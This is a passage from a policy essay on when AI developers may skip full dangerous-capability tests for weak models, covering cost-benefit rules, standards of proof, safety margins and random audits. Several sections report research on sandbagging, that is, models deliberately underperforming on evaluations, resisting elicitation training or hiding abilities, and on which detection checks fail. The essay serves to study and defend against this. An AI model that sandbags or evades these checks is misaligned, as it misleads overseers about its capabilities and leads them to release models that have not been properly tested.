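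The mistake about Yew is especially relevant to exemptions because it shows how a developer with a weak model could find it hard to prove that the model isn't hiding its capabilities. Yew was weak, but the red team had added layers that did nothing, so it appeared to have more parameters. The blue team expected better results from a model of that apparent size and took its poor performance as a sign of sandbagging.

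In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. For each task it tried, it trained a model on one transcript of Claude solving a problem correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it. But the team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in Oak's hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious of it. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points.

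Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance whenever a model had been sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing did not raise either sandbagger's score, so testing a helpful-only version does not protect against sandbagging. Adding noise to the weights was also unreliable. It raised scores by about 9% on average where models were sandbagging and by 4% where they performed well, but the results overlapped too much to tell the two apart.

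But the demonstrations caused false positives. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA's science questions, and the small model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Much of Oak's 35-point gain also had nothing to do with sandbagging, since the password raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

The blue team classified two of the five models correctly in this phase. That is a poor result, but five models are too few to measure how good the methods are. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

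False positives matter less when a developer is deciding whether a model is exempt than they did in the game. The developer needs to know what the model can do, and a higher score after one demonstration shows this whether the model was sandbagging or just needed an example. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detecting sandbagging is still important, because a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways.

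### Where the remedy may fail

A developer has to train the model on the task the developer is worried about, as Oak's case shows. For a multiple-choice screen, training may take hundreds of examples, as it did for Greenblatt and colleagues. For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can write a perfect demonstration. AISI also points out that outside testers often cannot train the model, so in many cases only the developer can do this.

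*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* offers a partial answer for tasks that people can't fully check. It reports that combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning reliably restored performance, even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. But as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes, the tasks were short and the researchers had trained the models to sandbag, so the behaviour may have been shallower than in a model that developed it on its own.

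Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own result. Jang, Falck and colleagues go further in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) and suggest that a capable model might resist training meant to bring out its abilities.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't help. In the auditing game, sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than honest models did. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that when ordinary models were asked eleven questions about sandbagging, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six. This check is therefore least reliable for the kind of model a developer might want to exempt.

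### Scores below chance

Psychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by asking them questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of them right by guessing, so someone who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would give 10%, and a score of about 6% or less would have been clear evidence that a model was avoiding correct answers. None of the twelve results was significantly below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

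Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse mostly because it favoured the options in the middle of the list, regardless of which answer was right. In a follow-up the same month, Cacioli moved the options around, and the model still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72% of questions when the answer was E and on 4% when the answer was A.

An unusual preference for certain letters might therefore be a better warning sign than a very low score, at least for small models. But Cacioli saw it in only one model and doesn't know how often honest models would show it under pressure.

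Some larger models can deliberately score low when told to. In November, Gan and colleagues told models to score at a chosen fraction of their ability on four-option questions. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro normally scored about 97%. Their scores barely changed when they were told to aim for 80%, but fell to 1.2% when they were told to aim much lower. A model that ignores the content of the questions, even one that picks the same letter every time, scores about 25%, so both must have been identifying the right answers and avoiding them. A smaller open model, with 4 billion parameters, stayed at about 90% whatever it was told.

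A score above chance is no evidence that a model answered honestly, although a score far below chance is strong evidence that it avoided the correct answers. When Gan and colleagues told a leading model to answer as a beginner would, it scored 32%, and its mistakes were spread naturally across the options. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to hit chosen scores, and it came within about two points of them. People who classified its mistakes could not distinguish them from those of a weaker model.

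### What Anthropic checked in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. They came from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and poor effort. A researcher then reviewed the grading of every transcript that received any score for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for seeming concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

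The grader found no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts. If it would have caught every case, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. If it would have caught only one case in ten, the true rate is probably below about 3%. If the model had been sandbagging as smoothly as Cedar, the grader might have missed every case.

Anthropic also looked for skills that seemed to disappear during training. It compared successive versions of the model on about 200 tasks and found eight on which a later version did clearly worse:

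- Three were weapons-related tasks on which later versions refused more often.
- Two were AI research tasks on which even the worst version did well.
- One was a cyber task on which the model behaved oddly when it had little room for text. The problem disappeared when it had more.
- Two were weapons-related tasks with few refusals. Anthropic had no clear explanation but thought the cause was harmless variation.

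This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the model revealing in words that it is sandbagging. But it can only find sandbagging that began partway through training, since a model that had underperformed from the first version would show no decline. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected", and relies partly on its view that current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it.

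In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi doubts that this will stay true as models improve. He thinks the best defence is to compare scores on dangerous tasks with scores on related harmless ones and investigate any mismatch. When he did this for Opus 4.6, he found it suspicious that the model had improved more on harmless biology tasks than on dangerous ones. A developer can make this comparison with little extra work, because it will usually have both sets of scores already. The comparison would not have exposed Cedar, which underperformed on harmless tasks too.

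### Whether a weak model could sandbag

The case for ignoring sandbagging in weak models is that it takes considerable skill. A model acting on its own initiative would have to recognise a test, work out that a high score was against its interests, and consistently underperform without making it obvious. Jang and colleagues list similar requirements for resisting training, and add that a model must be both able to form such a plan and inclined to act on it. Anthropic researchers have argued that weaker models are more trustworthy, partly because misaligned goals might emerge only in more capable ones.

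The experiments give this argument some support. Several small models did not underperform even when told to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that said they intended to sandbag on programming tasks but then wrote correct code.

But small models can sandbag when prompted or trained to. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* explains that researchers had considered whether only larger models could sandbag subtly, then found that Llama-3.1-8B did so effectively when told to imitate a weak model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about the same size to sandbag, and those models needed no plan or awareness of being tested.

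A dishonest developer could do the same to get a model past a regulator's screen. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A developer could also hide a capability by accident. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it. The developer would then believe the model was harmless, and its low scores would appear to confirm this.

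Arguing that a model is too weak to sandbag is also somewhat circular if low scores are the only evidence that it is weak. Training compute is better evidence, because a model can't alter how much its developer used. A screen that combined compute with benchmark scores would have flagged Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model that performed like one with 8 billion. If the screen had relied on the apparent number of parameters, it would also have flagged Yew, but Taylor and colleagues think that training on a demonstration would probably have cleared the model.

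## How much proof should be needed to skip a test

Any screen will sometimes miss a dangerous model because of a faulty test, poor elicitation or sandbagging. A developer that skips the full risk test saves time and money but accepts some chance of such a miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a miss is and partly on how the harm the full test could prevent compares with its cost.

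### A rule for skipping

On a simple cost-benefit view, a developer should skip the full test if

q × c × L < K

where

- q is the chance that the model is dangerous even though it scored low on the screen;
- c is the chance that the full test would catch the danger;
- L is the avoidable loss, meaning the harm the developer could expect to prevent by finding the danger before release; and
- K is the cost of the test, including the cost of delaying the release.

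The avoidable loss is much smaller than the worst catastrophe a model could contribute to, because most dangerous models will never contribute to one. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and releasing the model without extra safeguards would raise the chance of it by 1 in 1,000. The expected loss from the release is $100 million. If the safeguards would prevent half of that, the avoidable loss, L, is $50 million.

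Bayes' rule gives the value of q:

q = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the prior, the developer's estimate, before running the screen, of the chance that the model is dangerous. The miss rate, m, is the share of dangerous models that score low enough to skip the test, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless models that the screen flags. The formula gives the share of low-scoring models that are dangerous.

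### An example with invented figures

If 50 of 1,000 models (5%) are dangerous, a screen with a 20% miss rate flags 40 of them and exempts the other 10 from the test. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models and exempts 855. Of the 865 exempted models, 10, or 1.2%, are dangerous.

Suppose a full test costs $500,000 and would catch 80% of the dangerous models the screen excused. On average, testing an excused model prevents about 0.9% of the avoidable loss (80% of 1.2%). Skipping the test therefore pays only if the avoidable loss is under about $54 million. If the screen misses half of all dangerous models instead of a fifth, the limit falls to about $22 million.

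| Prior | Miss rate | Chance of danger after a low score | Skipping pays if the avoidable loss is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | $2.8 billion |
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | $279 million |
| 5% | 20% | 1.2% | $54 million |
| 5% | 50% | 2.8% | $22 million |
| 20% | 20% | 5.3% | $12 million |

The prior affects this decision most, and the false-alarm rate has little effect. Raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% in the main example only raises the chance of danger from 1.2% to 1.5%.

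A limit of $54 million is low compared with the harms that risk tests are meant to prevent. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The test in the example is worth running if, with a dangerous model, it would lower the chance of a $1 billion incident by more than 5.4 percentage points. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a reduction of about 0.054 percentage points is enough.

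The same rule applies to cheaper tests. If an automated test of the dangerous skill costs $5,000 and catches half of the dangerous models that the screen missed, it is still worth running whenever the avoidable loss exceeds about $865,000. To justify skipping the test, a developer would need a very low prior probability that the model is dangerous.

Small risks also add up. If a company grants 20 exemptions, each with a 1.2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 21%. The rule still supports each exemption, and testing all 20 models would have cost $10 million. But the company should expect to make a mistake eventually and have a way of finding it.

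### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the prior probability that a small or older model is dangerous. Very few models have crossed a capability threshold, and most of those are flagships, so there is no good record from which to estimate it. A developer that wants to skip a test can therefore choose a prior low enough to justify skipping it.

One remedy is to calculate how low the chance of danger must be to justify skipping the test. If the avoidable loss is $1 billion and the other figures stay the same, skipping is justified only if the chance of danger after a low score is below about 0.06%. With a screen that misses a fifth of dangerous models, the developer would have to believe, before seeing the score, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such models were dangerous. That may be obvious for a model as weak as GPT-2, but it is much harder to believe of one that outperforms last year's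 flagship.

The catch rate is also uncertain, and a single number may mislead. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a set of tests as a function that gives a detection rate for each level of danger. It assumes that more severe capabilities are harder for AI systems to achieve and that testers will look for them differently. A company could therefore have an 80% chance of noticing that a model can help a novice but a much lower chance of noticing that it can help an expert.

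The developer also pays for the test, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the company only 1% of the total loss to society, it saves money by skipping the test unless that total would reach $5.4 billion. Delay also hurts customers, who have to wait for a useful product, but they can usually use an older model in the meantime.

The 21% figure for 20 exemptions assumes that the errors are independent, and they often won't be. Exemptions that rely on the same reference model, for example, can all fail at once. In the extreme case, where all 20 are right or all 20 are wrong, the chance of any miss is only 1.2%, but a miss would leave the company with 20 dangerous models in use. The average number of misses is the same either way, but correlated errors are worse because a company can probably withdraw one model more easily than 20.

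The hardest problem is that the full test may miss a dangerous model for the same reason the screen did. The example assumes that the full test catches 80% of the dangerous models the screen missed, but these are likely to be the difficult ones. If both tests use the same clumsy scaffold, or the model is sandbagging on both, the full test might catch only 30% of them. The limit for skipping then rises from $54 million to $144 million, so a worse test appears to strengthen the case for an exemption even though the model is just as dangerous.

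The rule compares testing with not testing and does not show that the model is safe to release. A developer that skips a test because the test would not work still has to improve the test, add safeguards or hold the model back.

### Four standards of proof

Companies and regulators rarely state a probability, instead using phrases such as "strong evidence" that can mean very different levels of proof. The strictest standard, as written, is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter contains the "similarly safe or safer" clause. The table compares it with three weaker standards.

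| Standard | Who has to persuade whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: the risk is "conclusively ruled out" | The developer has to persuade the AI Office | The AI Office, from the developer's report |
| METR's template: "strong evidence" that the model lacks the ability | The developer's testers have to persuade a committee and an outside organisation | The outside organisation, and an external auditor once a year |
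| Google: the model is "unlikely to reach" a capability level | Google has to satisfy itself | Mainly Google |
| No alarming scores | Anyone who is worried has to persuade the developer | Possibly nobody |

The EU's phrase comes from a recital, one of the opening paragraphs that guide how to interpret the Code's commitments. According to the recital, developers will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. Read literally, this would disallow most exemptions based on a simple screen, including one that leaves a 1.2% chance of danger.

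Suppose "conclusive" meant a chance of danger below 0.1%. With a prior of 5%, the screen could miss no more than about 1.7% of dangerous models. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test the screen on about 175 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to flag every one. No developer has anywhere near that many. A screen could meet the standard only if the prior was very low or the developer had other evidence, such as a thorough inability argument.

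The Code's working rules require much less. Apart from the light benchmarks and the safety margin, a developer that uses the "similarly safe or safer" clause mostly has to be unaware of any good reason to think the risk is higher, rather than conclusively rule it out. The developer must also give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first, but under the Code it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

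METR asks for less certainty than the recital requires, but for more work. The template requires strong evidence only above its minimum thresholds. That evidence is generally an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is incapable of causing the harm.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind was confident that Gemini 3 Flash was "unlikely to reach" any critical level. In September 2026, it made a stronger claim in almost the same words, saying it was confident that Gemini 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical level or any of the lower tracked levels. "Unlikely" could mean a chance of 1% or of 20%. On the earlier figures, a 20% chance would justify a full test for any avoidable loss above about $3 million. Google may have meant a much smaller chance, but readers of the model cards can't tell.

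Anthropic has also changed its wording. Its 2025 policy let it release a model under ordinary protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic accepts that the argument about sabotage can be fairly simple at first and rely heavily on what the model cannot do, which suits weak models. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. The blogger Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such a flexible standard ultimately depends on trust.

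The weakest standard is the absence of alarming scores, which a developer can meet by testing badly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to this standard, because low automated scores are enough for its advisory group to recommend no further action. OpenAI partly compensates in its other framework, where it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability and adds a safety margin.

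### The case for making developers prove safety

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two views of who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies commonly have to in other high-risk industries.

Righetti's own reasoning implies that policymakers would find it difficult to prove a model dangerous. He argues that a model is probably safe in one respect if it fails a test of that dangerous ability, but that passing the test doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a non-expert build a weapon. A regulator that had to prove danger therefore couldn't rely on a high benchmark score. It might need to run an uplift trial for months while the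 model was on sale.

Developers are also much better placed to gather the evidence. They have the weights, know what data went into the model and can fine-tune it, while outside testers often can't. If regulators must prove danger, a developer may benefit from not testing, because any worrying result could be used against it. Requiring developers to prove safety instead gives them a reason to test.

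Leading companies have sometimes accepted this burden of proof for their strongest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI first turned on its safeguards for High capability with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. For weaker models, developers more often treat the lack of evidence as a reason to do less. This can be reasonable, since a weak model has a lower prior probability of being dangerous, but the developer should explain why it thinks that probability is low.

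### The case against

Cost is the most obvious objection, especially for small companies. Anthropic recommends trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. The EU's Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports. These concessions make sense when they reduce paperwork, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, so a company's size alone doesn't justify weaker evidence.

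Competition is a more serious worry. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses to put protections in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore recommends its most demanding standards to the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. The argument is strongest for measures that could delay a flagship model for months, and weaker for a few days of automated tests on a minor model. It also supports a common legal standard at least as much as a low one.

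A heavy burden can also give a company reasons to avoid bad news. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could lead to very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Similarly, if losing an exemption means months of work, the team that runs the screen has a reason to choose an easy benchmark or interpret a borderline score generously. This is a reason to have someone else check the result and to keep the next step after a failed screen moderate.

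Finally, critics can object that testing can never show that no user will find a prompt or tool that makes the model dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that it is impossible to anticipate every harmful scenario, or every capability that could enable one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

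This is a good objection to the EU's word "conclusively", but not to placing the burden on developers, because a standard can require a low probability instead of certainty. A developer that fails to meet the standard also still has options. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, but it didn't rely on that judgment alone. It also published a sabotage risk report, the kind it had promised for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

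On balance, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has the information and gains most from the release. The amount of proof required should depend on the stakes. With the earlier figures, if the avoidable loss is ten times larger, the chance of danger must be ten times lower to justify skipping the test.

### A written reason and a safety margin

Whatever the standard, a developer is less likely to abuse an exemption if it has to write down the reason. The EU already requires this under the "similarly safe or safer" clause. The Code also asks every developer to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail, and OpenAI's governance framework includes documenting such conditions too. In addition, the Code asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, because a reader may spot a crashed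 tool or a refusal that the score doesn't show.

Conditions for ending an exemption work best if they are specific. A developer might state that an exemption ends if the model scores above 40% on a set of hacking challenges, or if customers become able to fine-tune it. The public card for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives a reason for the exemption but no condition that would end it. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that companies now answer to the public for a model partly through documents like these. The documents can serve that purpose only if they include the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

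The developer also needs a safety margin, because a low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative margins for this reason. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that evidence that a model lacks an ability must account for sandbagging, later training and added tools. The Code lists similar factors, along with how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

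A developer can set the score that triggers a full test by subtracting these allowances from the score at which danger begins. Suppose danger begins at 60 on some test. Better elicitation might add 15 points, improvements over the life of the exemption might add 8, and measurement error could account for 5. The trigger should then be 60 − 15 − 8 − 5 = 32. According to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic had informal names for these two levels. The "red line" was the capability threshold, and the "yellow line" was the score above which the company could no longer rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

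The allowances are hard to estimate. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict the size of its buffer with its techniques, so in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that neither problem had added much risk.

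A wider margin means fewer misses but more false alarms. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose a lower trigger halves the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The developer would run 195 more full tests, at a cost of $97.5 million, and catch four more dangerous models on average. That is about $24 million per additional model caught, compared with $54 million if the developer tested every model that the original screen excused. Lowering the trigger is therefore a cheaper way to reduce misses than abandoning the screen.

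### Random tests of exempted models

A company can estimate its screen's miss rate by running the full test on a random sample of exempted models. OpenAI's periodic deep dives serve a similar purpose, although its framework doesn't mention picking models at random. METR's template doesn't require such checks.

Suppose a company screens 100 models. The screen flags 14, and full tests find that four of these are dangerous. The company then fully tests 20 of the 86 exempted models, chosen at random, and finds one more dangerous model. If the same proportion holds for all 86, the screen has missed about 4.3 of about 8.3 dangerous models, a miss rate of roughly 52%. This estimate is very rough, because one case in 20 is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from nearly zero to about 25%. But the result would still be a strong reason to stop relying on the screen until the company knew what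 had gone wrong.

Random tests can reveal that a screen is bad much more easily than they can confirm that it works. A company that exempts 20 models a year might test four of them, for $2 million. If 30% of its exempted models are dangerous and the full test catches 80% of those, the company has about a two-in-three chance of finding one that year. If only 1.2% are dangerous, the chance is about 4%, so a clean result is weak evidence that the screen works. To show with 95% confidence that the proportion was below 1.2%, the company would need more than 320 clean tests, and developers would have to pool their results for years to get that many.

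One way to get some evidence with less work is to run the screen on models that full tests have already found to be dangerous. If it flags 30 out of 30, the miss rate for models of that kind is probably below 10%. But most of those models would be strong flagships, which almost any screen will flag. The result would be little evidence that the screen catches a small model with one unusual skill, and no evidence about dangerous models that both the screen and the full test miss.

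An outsider should choose the sample, because a developer could otherwise pick the models it is most sure about. METR's template already calls for a yearly external audit. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The EU could keep exempting most "similarly safe or safer" models from independent evaluation but require it for a few chosen at random.

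### Expiry dates and re-testing

An exemption should also have an end date, because elicitation keeps improving. METR limits the gap between full evaluations to six months. The EU's six-monthly updates don't apply to a model that counts as similarly safe on every risk, so its exemption can last indefinitely unless something undermines it.

The safety margin can help the developer decide how long an exemption should last. In the example above, the developer allowed 8 points for later improvements. If new prompts and tools added about 2 points a month, they would use up that allowance in four months. When the exemption expires, the developer can repeat the screen with the best current tools and, if the score is still below the trigger, renew the exemption without running the full test.

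Very short deadlines can backfire. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, and it later doubled the limit. An expiry date is also of little use for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Some changes should end an exemption immediately. The Code gives further training, access to new tools and more computing time as examples of changes that can require a developer to update its report. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. For example, Google's reasons for exempting the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash had very little bearing on the version it later fine-tuned for cybersecurity.

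Developers will find it harder to notice changes that other people make. A customer may connect an exempted model to laboratory software, or a hobbyist may publish a scaffold that doubles the model's score on hacking tasks. The Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of how people are using a model. It also treats a material improvement in testing methods as a reason to reconsider an assessment, even if the model and its users have not changed.
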